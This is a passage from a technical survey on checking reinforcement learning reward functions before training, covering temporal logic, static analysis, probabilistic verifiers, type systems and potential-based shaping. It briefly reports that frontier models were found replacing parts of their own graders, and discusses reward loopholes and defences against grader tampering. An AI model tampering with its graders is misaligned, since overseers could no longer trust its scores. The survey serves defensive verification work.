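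A tool can check whether two machines are equivalent by running them side by side. It starts from the pair of start states, follows every possible input from each pair it reaches, and compares the two rewards. Machines with 10 and 12 states have at most 120 pairs to check. If the tool finds no mismatch, the machines give the same rewards on every history of any length. But the number of possible inputs doubles with each proposition, so 20 propositions give about a million inputs to try for each pair.

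A tool can also find every loop with a positive total reward in the machine. For example, if a delivery robot's machine gives 1 point for picking up a parcel and nothing for putting it down, the two moves form a loop worth 1 point, which is the circling loophole. Standard graph algorithms find such loops in polynomial time. Some loops may be physically impossible, and the tool needs a model of the environment to rule them out.

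The guarantees cover the machine but not the labelling function. If a camera and a neural network determine whether "at the goal" is true, two equivalent machines will still give the same rewards, but both may reward the agent in the wrong place.

### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes which whole runs are acceptable. It combines propositions using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express three standard control tasks in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is "G up", driving a car to the top of a hill is "F goal", and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is "F G up". An LTL formula used as a training objective gives a run 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if not.

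A tool can check a formula for several kinds of mistake before training. A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one run satisfies it, and *realisable* if some system can guarantee it whatever the environment does. For example, "the robot brakes exactly when an obstacle will appear at the next step" is satisfiable, because a robot could brake at the right moments by luck, but it is not realisable, because the robot would have to foresee obstacles. Checking satisfiability is in PSPACE and checking realisability is in 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time), according to *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues.

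*Vacuity* is a less obvious mistake. A system can satisfy "every request eventually gets a grant" because it never receives a request. Hardware verification tools check for this after a design passes. IBM researchers reported in the 1990s that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. A reward can fail in the same way, for example when a robot earns full marks for "always slow down before touching glass" in a simulator that contains no glass.

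Fisman and colleagues extend the check to formulas without a system to test them on. They call a formula *inherently vacuous* if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing what the formula requires. Their example is "always, if busy, then eventually grant; and always, if not busy, then eventually grant". The condition "busy" makes no difference, so the formula just requires grants to keep coming. They argue that similar patterns are hard to notice in long specifications. The check is in PSPACE, or in 2EXPTIME for systems that must respond to an environment, the same complexity classes as the more basic checks.

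LTL only distinguishes success from failure. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities over stated periods of time. STL also allows a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula (*Feedback Makes Perfect*, 2026). For "the velocity error stays below 0.5 for the first 10 seconds", the usual score is the smallest value of 0.5 − e over that period, where e is the velocity error. A run whose error peaks at 0.3 scores 0.2, and one whose error peaks at 0.8 scores −0.3. This kind of score can serve as a reward for the whole run.

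| Restriction | Questions answered | Worst-case cost | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite table | Any question about single rewards | One pass through the table | Tasks with images or continuous measurements |
| Loop-free code, fixed-size inputs | Any question about single rewards | NP-hard | Tasks with inputs of unlimited length |
| Linear arithmetic | Bounds, effect of one input, equality of two rewards | Polynomial without branches, up to doubly exponential | Limiting mechanical power or squared distance |
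| Real polynomials | The same | Doubly exponential | Tasks that depend on sines of angles |
| Exponentials and sines, bounded ranges | The same, up to a tolerance δ | NP-complete for finding one input | Tasks that need exact equality or unlimited ranges |
| Reward machine | Equality on all histories, loops that pay | Polynomial in states, exponential in propositions | Matching two counts that can grow without limit |
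| LTL | Satisfiability, vacuity, realisability | PSPACE, or 2EXPTIME for realisability | Trading one goal off against another |

### Tasks that rewards cannot express

Restricting the language leaves open whether any reward can express the task. The standard reward function is Markov, so it cannot depend on earlier steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some simple tasks have no Markov reward. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where always going north is as good as always going east, but mixing the two is wrong.

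A smaller example from the same paper shows why. An agent has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing action 1 in both states is also optimal, although the task forbids it. A reward machine can express the grid task because it can store the direction of the first move and penalize any change.

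Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a known environment with finitely many states, and constructs one if so. It uses linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints. If the reward may take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

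### Objectives that cannot be learned with guarantees

Temporal logic can express many tasks that Markov rewards cannot, but learning them is harder. An objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of steps. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues (2021) prove that an objective in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "True now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" does not, because a run that has not yet reached the goal may still reach it.

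The argument uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action is which, so the agent can only guess until it has left the start state. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of showing any difference. For any number of attempts, a small enough p makes them almost useless. Yet repeating the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one never does.

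In the 2023 paper, however, Yang and colleagues prove that an objective is learnable if it is *computable*, meaning that a program can approximate its value to any precision from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted rewards meet this condition, as do reward machines with a discount factor. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the return.

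Discounting gives a guarantee partly by making the task less demanding. In the two-environment example, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is worth only about 0.0001 after discounting, because the agent takes a million attempts on average to get there. Both actions are then nearly optimal, so a learner that picks the wrong one still meets the guarantee.

Learnability does not require a restricted language either. The sum of the step-counting reward, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, is computable, so it is learnable in this sense. But it is undecidable whether that sum is ever above zero. A guarantee that a reward can be learned is therefore little evidence that anyone can check it beforehand.

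Some questions about an agent's behaviour can be undecidable even with the simplest reward. In many tasks the agent cannot see the full state, as when a robot has a camera but no map. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, for such tasks with no limit on the number of steps, no procedure can always tell whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This holds even when the environment has finitely many states and the reward is a table with 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else. A simpler reward language cannot remove the difficulty, because it comes from the environment and from what the agent can observe. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many plans to compare.

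### Can people read these specifications?

A solver can confirm that a formula has a property, but a person has to judge whether the formula describes the right task. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

They then ran a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for one team's movements. They had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

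Participants tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Accepting a flawed specification is the more dangerous error when checking a reward. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

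*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two simpler kinds of specification. Goals were lists of facts that should be true at the end, and rewards were tables of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts are true. The main studies had 30 participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen watched a video of a robot and wrote specifications that would produce the same behaviour. About 47% of their reward tables were correct, but only 18% of their goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When the videos marked which facts had become false, the gap disappeared, though only five people took part in that version. Participants still found goals easier to write, and took almost twice as long to write rewards.

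The other fifteen read a specification and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. These scores are about twice the score in the capture-the-flag study, but the tasks were very different. Rani and colleagues used small, predictable environments with six or seven facts, and each question covered a few particular behaviours. Siu and colleagues asked about every plan that a formula allows, and they suspect that many participants looked for only one winning plan.

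Solvers are good at checking every case, while people seem to do better with particular examples. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification, but they want such aids tested before anyone claims they work. A solver's counterexamples could provide some of these examples. A designer who has overlooked the effect of the outer max may understand it at once after seeing two runs at the wrong speed that both earn 0, even though one uses ten times the torque of the other.

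## How much can be proved about unrestricted reward code?

Most reward functions are already written in Python, and few designers will rewrite theirs in a restricted language just to make it easier to check. Sound analysis can still prove a good deal about such code, though it will raise some false alarms.

### Running a program on ranges of values

The main theory behind sound analysers is *abstract interpretation*. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The analyser runs the program on sets of values instead of single values. Each set must contain every value that a variable could have at a given point in the program, and it may contain others. This *over-approximation* makes the analysis sound, because if no value in the set breaks a rule, no real run does either.

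Intervals are the simplest kind of set, because the analyser only has to store two numbers for each. For the walking robot, the velocity error e ranges from 0 to 2 and the torque sum T from 0 to 10,000. The analyser works outwards from there:

| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| e² | 0 to 4 |
| −e²/0.25 | −16 to 0 |
| exp(−e²/0.25) | 0 to 1 |
| 0.0002·T | 0 to 2 |
| exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002·T | −2 to 1 |
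| max(0, exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002·T) | 0 to 1 |

The analyser rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so the exponential's interval starts at 0 rather than its true minimum of about 0.0000001. These six calculations cover every pair of e and T. *Canopy* (2024), a method for training controllers that manage network congestion, uses the same kind of interval for the system's state, the controller's action and the reward.

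Loops need an extra step. In the Python version of the reward, the counter `off_pace` starts at 0 and each call may add 1. The analyser finds the interval 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and would never finish. When a bound keeps moving, *widening* replaces it with infinity, which here gives 0 to ∞ and ends the sequence. A further pass adds nothing outside this interval, so it covers any number of calls. Widening makes the analysis less precise. For a loop that counts to 100 and stops, it also gives 0 to ∞ at first, although a second pass that uses the exit test can bring the interval back to 0 to 100.

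In the loop over contact points, the analyser can show that the reward's upper bound depends on the sign convention for `sliding`, even though it has only part of the code. Each pass adds `contact.sliding / contact.force` to `slip`. If the interval for the force includes 0, the analyser raises an alarm at the division. If `sliding` can be negative, widening gives −∞ to ∞ for `slip`, and the analyser can no longer prove an upper bound on the reward. If the force is always positive and `sliding` is never negative, `slip` ranges from 0 to ∞ and the reward stays between 0 and 1, however many contacts there are.

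The analyser has proved that the reward lies between 0 and 1 if the function returns, but not that the loop ends. To prove that a loop ends, an analyser looks for a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero, such as the number of contacts left. This code provides no such number, because a faulty simulator could link the last contact back to the first.

Rice's theorem still applies, so interval analysis is imprecise for some programs. For the step-counting reward, which is 1 once a machine M has halted and 0 before then, it gives a range of 0 to 1 whether or not M ever halts. That range is correct but doesn't settle whether the reward is always 0.

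### A false alarm and how to remove it

*A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes abstract interpretation as sound and sometimes complete approximation. Intervals work well for the walking robot because e and T each appear only once in the formula, but they do badly when the same quantity appears twice.

Suppose a reward pays for progress towards a goal:

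r = old distance − new distance

Distances range from 0 to 10 metres, so the interval for one step is −10 to 10. Now suppose the agent takes four steps and ends where it started, passing through the distances d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₀ again. Its return is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) + (d₃ − d₀) = 0

A loop therefore earns a total of zero. But interval analysis adds four intervals of −10 to 10 and gets −40 to 40, because it treats the d₁ that the first step subtracts and the d₁ that the second step adds as unrelated numbers. A designer who used it to check whether a loop can earn a positive total would get a false alarm.

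*Relational domains* fix this by storing relationships between variables. Let G be the total reward so far and d the current distance. Each step adds to G the amount it subtracts from d, so G + d always equals the starting distance d₀. G must therefore be 0 whenever the agent returns to its starting distance, however long the loop. The *polyhedra* domain can store this equation because it allows any linear inequality between variables. The faster *octagon* domain allows only constraints on one or two variables, such as x + y ≤ 6, so it can store the equation only if d₀ is a known constant. Interval analysis takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables, while octagons can take cubic time and polyhedra exponential time. Analysers therefore tend to apply the slower domains to small groups of variables.

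The extra work is worthwhile when the reward really is faulty. Suppose the designer writes max(0, old distance − new distance), which creates the circling loophole. Interval analysis bounds the total reward for the four-step loop between 0 and 40, so it flags both the faulty reward and the correct one. A relational analysis can use the fact that a step ending at distance d gains at most 10 − d, and the next step at most d. Two consecutive steps then earn at most 10, and four earn at most 20. An agent that starts 10 metres away and goes to the goal and back twice earns exactly 20.

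The proof that the correct version gives zero total reward for loops applies to the undiscounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gains 10 metres in one step and loses them in the next gets a total reward of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

### Which inputs can affect the reward?

*Dependency analysis* starts from the returned value and works backwards. A variable depends on everything in the expression that sets it, and on the condition of any branch that determines whether that expression runs. In the Python reward, the value returned by the last line depends on the velocity error, the torques, the contacts and the counter. The counter depends on the speed at every earlier step, through the test `e > 0.5`, even though no speed appears in the line that increases it. The early return makes the reward also depend on `look_ahead`, and therefore on everything in the simulator that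 `look_ahead` reads.

If the analysis finds no route from an input to the reward, that proves that changing the input can't change the reward. Finding a route shows only that the input may matter, because an expression such as T − T counts as a route from T even though its value is always zero. A missing route can expose a mistake, such as a reward for following a commanded speed that doesn't depend on that speed. It can also rule out a form of cheating, for example when a grader's score has no route from a file that the model can edit. The analysis doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the reward.

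### Following paths one at a time

*Symbolic execution* runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for taking each one. For every path, an SMT solver looks for an input that meets the recorded conditions and breaks the rule. If the solver finds one, the designer gets a concrete example to inspect, which an interval alarm does not provide.

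For each number of contacts, the Python reward has four paths, because the error is either above 0.5 or not, and the robot either falls or doesn't. For zero to ten contacts, that makes 44 paths. The solver can find the division by zero as soon as it checks the paths with one contact. But each additional contact adds four paths, so if the number of contacts has no limit, the search never covers them all.

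*Bounded model checking* copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, translates the result into one formula, and gives it to the solver. For a robot with two feet and four contact points per foot, eight copies should be enough. If the solver can also prove that the loop never makes a ninth pass, the result covers every run. The solver can't prove this for the Python reward, because the simulator determines the length of the chain.

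A check that covers a limited number of calls can miss faults that build up slowly. Suppose the designer wants to know whether a robot that moves at exactly the right speed, with no effort and no slipping, always earns a positive reward. A check of 100 calls finds no violation, because the counter can subtract at most 0.1 in that many calls, and the reward reaches 0 only after 1,000 steps at the wrong speed. Interval analysis with widening covers any number of calls and raises an alarm at once, though it can't show when the fault appears.

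### Bounding the expected reward

When a program makes random choices, a designer usually wants to bound an average. The standard tool is the *weakest preexpectation*. For a program S and a quantity f, wp[S](f) is the expected value of f after S has run, as a function of the state in which S starts. One calculates it backwards through the program with rules such as these:

- wp[x := E](f) is f with E in place of x.
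- wp[S₁; S₂](f) = wp[S₁](wp[S₂](f)).
- If the program runs S₁ with probability p and S₂ otherwise, the result is p·wp[S₁](f) + (1 − p)·wp[S₂](f).

*Highly Incremental* (2026) adds a `reward` statement to such programs, so the program text specifies how much reward to give and when. The same backward calculation gives the expected total reward.

A loop could run any number of times, so it needs a different method. The user proposes an *invariant* I, a formula meant to be an upper bound on the expected final value from every state. The verifier checks that I is at least f when the loop stops, and that the expected value of I after one more pass never exceeds its value before that pass. If both conditions hold, a rule called Park induction guarantees that I is an upper bound.

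*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that automates these checks with an SMT solver. In one example, a loop tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 1 to a counter c, and tails ends the loop. The claim to check is that the loop adds at most 1 to c on average.

A natural first invariant is c + 1. While the game is running, its expected value after one more toss is ½(c + 2) + ½(c + 1) = c + 1.5. This exceeds c + 1, so Caesar rejects the invariant, even though the claim is true. The expected value is too large because c + 1 allows for another point even after tails has ended the game. If the invariant is c + 1 during the game and c afterwards, the expected value is ½(c + 2) + ½c = c + 1, and the proof succeeds.

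The invariant gives an upper bound, which following more and more runs could not do. This is consistent with the hardness results of Kaminski and colleagues, because someone still has to find the invariant, and no procedure can always find one. Schröer and colleagues plan to add automatic search for invariants, including with language models. A bad guess from a language model could waste time but could not produce a false proof, because the verifier checks every proposed invariant.

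Caesar can also leave some choices open and assume the ones that give the highest result. An upper bound then holds for every policy, including policies not yet trained. In the coin game, suppose the player may stop before any toss. Stopping yields c, which is less than c + 1, so the same invariant proves that no strategy gains more than 1 point on average.

Lower bounds need conditions beyond the reversed inequality. For example, the expected result of a loop that runs forever and does nothing counts as 0 because the loop never finishes, but an invariant of one million stays the same on every pass and so meets the reversed condition. Caesar has separate rules for lower bounds and warns users about unsound combinations.

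Applying Caesar to robot rewards would take considerable work. It handles only zero and positive values, so a designer would have to bound penalties separately. Schröer and colleagues also expect difficulties in machine learning projects, which rely heavily on random draws from continuous distributions. Verification was almost instant on most test cases in an earlier evaluation, but they caution that performance depends strongly on the program and the proof rule.

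### A fault finder for reinforcement learning code

Other tools look for common mistakes and do not try to prove anything. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) examined 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues about four popular frameworks and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, sorted into 11 types. The types concern interaction with the environment (such as forgetting to reset it), exploration (such as never trying random actions), updates to neural networks, and the networks' output layers.

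None of the 11 types concerns the design of the reward. Three of the 19 researchers and developers surveyed commented on how to define the problem, including the reward function, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not consider this directly related to program faults. A later taxonomy, *muPRL* (2024), has a category for reward functions, which includes rewards that don't account for all the trajectories an agent might take.

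Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, which parses a program into a graph whose nodes stand for parts such as the environment, the exploration strategy and the main network. Each of its rules describes a faulty pattern in this graph. For instance, one rule matches a program that initialises an environment but whose graph has no node for advancing it to the next state.

DRLinter found the faults in all 15 synthetic programs, which the team made by inserting known types of faults into a working program. On six real programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. The real programs came from the same collection of posts that the team used to define the fault types, so that test was not independent. DRLinter handles only one learning algorithm, deep Q-networks, and only in programs that use the OpenAI Gym and TensorFlow libraries.

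DRLinter is not sound, so a clean report doesn't prove that a program is free of even the 11 types of fault it checks for. In one real program, it reported a poor exploration rate but missed an unsuitable activation function because its graphs leave out the details of neural networks. It raised no false alarms on six programs, but that doesn't show that it would raise none on others.

### What gets in the way in practice

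Python lets a running program change almost anything. If another file replaces `math.exp` with a different function, the walking robot's reward changes although its own code does not. A strictly sound analyser would have to allow for this at every call, and could then prove very little. Practical tools assume that it doesn't happen. That assumption is reasonable for most robot code but risky for a grader that runs a model's submission in the same process. According to the documentation of *rewardprobe*, a tool for testing reward functions, the evaluation organisation METR found frontier models replacing parts of their own graders in this way.

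Libraries for *tensors*, or arrays of numbers, create different problems. Robot simulators often compute rewards for thousands of robots at once, so an analyser needs a correct model of each array operation. The outer `max` in the Python reward turns NaN into 0.0, which can hide a fault, but PyTorch's `maximum` returns NaN if either value is NaN. Mistakes in array shapes can also occur without raising an error. If the speeds of 4,096 robots are stored as a column and their targets as a flat list, subtracting them compares every robot with every target and produces about 16.8 million numbers.

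Some projects restrict the language for reasons other than verification. *Text2Touch* (2025), in which a language model writes rewards for a robot hand that works by touch, tells the model that its code must be compatible with TorchScript, a subset of Python with fixed types that PyTorch can compile. TorchScript removes much of the dynamic behaviour that hinders analysis, and its types alone rule out some faults, but it still allows unbounded loops. Verifiers for mainstream languages also use restricted subsets. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) describes writing an algorithm in such a subset and adding a specification and proofs.

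A physics simulator is harder to analyse, because it is a large compiled program and the reward code receives only its results. The analyser can assume that a call might return anything, which leads to many false alarms, or a person can write down what the simulator guarantees. For the Python reward, suppose that every simulator call returns, all measurements are finite numbers, forces are positive, sliding is never negative, and the chain of contacts has at most eight entries. An analyser can then prove that the function returns a reward between 0 and 1. The proof holds only if these assumptions are true, but the program can check most of them as it runs and stop training if one fails. The designer still can't work out from these assumptions how torque affects the chance of a fall, because that depends on the physics.

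### Recent tools for reward code

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies sound static analysis or solvers to reward code. More of it uses program analysis as a source of reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a language model with a verifier that checks programs against specifications. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards for generated code, including one from a static analyser. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses a method closer to analysing reward code, since it computes upper bounds on the objective for families of unfinished programs.

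The most direct attempt is *goodhart* (Sheridan, 2026), an open-source tool that uses 44 rules to check rewards before training. Some rules look for loops that let an agent collect reward repeatedly, and others for rewards it can collect by standing still. According to the project, 24 of the rules are linked to machine-checked proofs, but four of these are heuristics whose proofs explain only why the problem matters.

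In one example, reaching the goal earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and a run lasts up to 500 steps. The tool warns that dying scores higher than surviving. An agent that cannot find the goal loses 5 points over a full run, so it does best to die early. But an agent that can reach the goal within 100 steps does better by going there, so the warning mainly concerns agents that have not yet learned how to reach it.

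*goodhart* works from a description of the reward that lists each term's type and size. Designers can attach this description to a Python function and have both use the same constants, but the function's formula can still stop matching the description. For example, if someone replaced the robot's velocity with its absolute value, the function would start to reward walking backwards while the description stayed the same. The project also lists faults that the tool can't detect, including exploits of the physics engine and missing reward terms.

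Systems that generate reward code with language models mostly check the code by running it. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, Eureka trains a policy with each candidate reward and ranks the candidates by the environment's measure of success. The survey adds that Code-as-Monitor, which generates checks that robots use as they work, confirms that each check runs but does not compare it with the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses measurements from training to decide how to revise a reward, but its rules raised false alarms on walking tasks, which have no clear point of success.

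Static checks could avoid some of this training. In *RDA* (2026), the prompt for the Eureka baseline tells the model to keep each part of the reward between 0 and 1. A prompt cannot guarantee this, but interval analysis could often confirm it for each candidate before training. Static checks could also find duplicates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka produced several rewards in the same round that differed in wording but not in meaning. One pair differed mainly in the name of a term, which was `forward_velocity_reward` in one and `velocity_reward` in the other. If duplicates combine the same terms linearly, a solver can prove that they are equal, and the system then needs to train only one of them.

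## What can type systems and proof checkers guarantee about a reward?

Interval analysis works on reward code as written, but a *type system* needs some help from the author. Every expression has a type, which the author declares or the compiler infers, and the compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules for combining types. In a sound type system, every accepted program has the property the system guarantees, but the compiler also rejects some correct programs. For example, suppose a reward function returns a number if n·(n + 1) is even and text otherwise. The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the function never returns text. Most compilers reject it anyway, because their rules don't include that fact.

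By Rice's theorem, any sound checker that always finishes must reject some programs that have the property it checks for. The programmer can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes. The guarantee also holds after later edits, because an edit that breaks the property won't compile.

### Five kinds of types

The examples here use an invented notation. *Units of measure* attach a physical unit to each number, as the language F# allows. In the walking robot's reward, the exponential term is a plain number but T is a sum of squared torques, so the compiler refuses to subtract one from the other until the weight has a unit too:

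```
r = exp(-e²/0.25 (m/s)²) - 0.0002 * T               # rejected: T is in (N·m)²
r = exp(-e²/0.25 (m/s)²) - 0.0002 per (N·m)² * T    # accepted
```

This catches a designer who passes in plain torques instead of squared ones. It can't show whether 0.0002 is a sensible price for effort.

*Refinement types* add a condition to an ordinary type:

```
reward : (e: real in [0, 2], T: real in [0, 10000]) -> real in [0, 1]
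reward(e, T) = max(0, exp(-e²/0.25) - 0.0002*T)
```

The compiler checks the declared range with an SMT solver. Every call to `reward` must pass arguments that the solver can prove are in range. If the solver can't find a proof, the compiler rejects the program, even if the bound holds.

A *termination checker* looks for a number that falls on every pass, as an analyser does, but rejects the program if it finds none:

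```
slip(contacts) = 0                                            if contacts is empty
slip(contacts) = ratio(first(contacts)) + slip(rest(contacts))   otherwise
```

A finite list gets shorter at every call, so this version passes, whereas the Python loop over `contact.next` fails. A checker also rejects some programs that probably stop. One such program starts with a positive whole number, repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The program has stopped for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does.

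*Effect types* record what a function may do besides computing its result:

```
reward : State -> Number                             # may only compute
reward : State -> Number with {clock, simulator}     # may also use these two
```

The Python reward wouldn't compile under the first signature because it updates a global counter and calls `look_ahead` on the simulator. Its author would have to pass the counter in as an input, which would make the dependence on history visible in the signature. Haskell works roughly this way, but its `unsafePerformIO` function hides effects from the type system, so the guarantee holds only for code that avoids it.

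*Information-flow types* label inputs and restrict where they can go:

```
notes : untrusted text;   score : trusted number
score = tests_passed + length(notes)                 # rejected
```

They guarantee *noninterference*, which means that two runs that differ only in the untrusted input give the same score. The compiler therefore also rejects an `if` statement that tests `notes` and sets `score` in one of its branches. A grader's score must depend on something the model wrote, so the designer has to decide which parts of the model's output may affect the score.

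Termination checks and effect types cover how a reward program executes, while units, refinements and information-flow labels cover the function that maps inputs to a single reward. None of the five is enough on its own to establish properties of returns or behaviour. Some reward code uses ordinary static types, for example through TorchScript, but published rewards that use any of these five are hard to find.

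The nearest example comes from economics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. According to the theorem, someone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Li's code gives each lottery a refinement type, which allows only lists of non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. Lean rejects 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 because they add up to 1.1. The types constrain the lotteries but not the utility function, which can assign any values to the outcomes.

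Lean's types can express any theorem, including one about returns, but someone must still prove it. For one useful class of rewards, a short proof covers every case.

### Potential-based shaping

A robot that earns a reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Designers often add a bonus for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, and a careless bonus creates the circling loophole. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of the following form leaves the optimal policies unchanged:

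F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the *potential*, is a function that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. To see why the bonus is harmless, add it up over three steps, discounting each step as the return does:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. The sum *telescopes* in the same way for any number of steps N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result as

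shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) raises or lowers every policy's score by the same amount. If γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero, the ranking of policies stays the same, including which are optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the cancellation happens on every trajectory, so the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

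The end term vanishes in runs that never end if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In runs that end, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state. Grześ gives an example of what happens otherwise. An agent can finish in state g₁, which pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, or in g₂, which pays 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, g₁ is worth 1,000γ and g₂ is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Cancelling the shaping bonus on the last step doesn't help, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier.

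A designer can write the whole construction once:

```python
def shaped(s, a, s2, done):
    return base(s, a, s2) + gamma * (0 if done else phi(s2)) - phi(s)
```

The code for `phi` can be a formula or a neural network, and it can be inaccurate or buggy, as long as it returns a finite number within some bound and gives the same number for a state when the agent arrives there and when it leaves. A termination check, a refinement type and an effect type that rules out clocks and hidden counters can guarantee this. These properties of single calls ensure that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under `base`. They don't guarantee that `base` itself is right, so if it rewards crashing, the shaped reward does too.

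Potentials may also change over time, as long as the value added on arriving in a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines whether the guarantee still holds when a training system stores and reuses past rewards, as many do. If Φ has changed since the system stored a reward, the terms may no longer cancel. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports later work showing that one attempt to extend this approach, a method for converting rewards into potential-based form, could alter the optimal policy after all.

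### What the shaping guarantee leaves out

Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99, and an agent stands still 10 metres away. It receives a bonus of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 for every step it stands there. If it waits forever, the discounted total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that walks to the goal also receives a discounted total of 10, because Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the end. The total bonus is the same either way, so which behaviour is better depends only on the original reward.

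However, a learning algorithm receives rewards for single steps long before it can estimate whole returns, and those rewards can mislead it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in small grid worlds, including one with lava that ends the run. A potential based on straight-line distance is negative everywhere except in final states, where it has to be zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonus from dying is no larger than the bonus from arriving. Yet early in training, agents with this potential died in lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping, and they learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest open path did speed up learning on the lava task.

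Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the shaping bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values come from the potential Φ. A poor choice of potential can therefore slow learning, as a poor first guess would, but it doesn't change the best policy.

For comparison, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with the bonus max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which has the circling loophole. An agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever collects about 2.0 in discounted bonus, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

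### Rewarding a model for proofs

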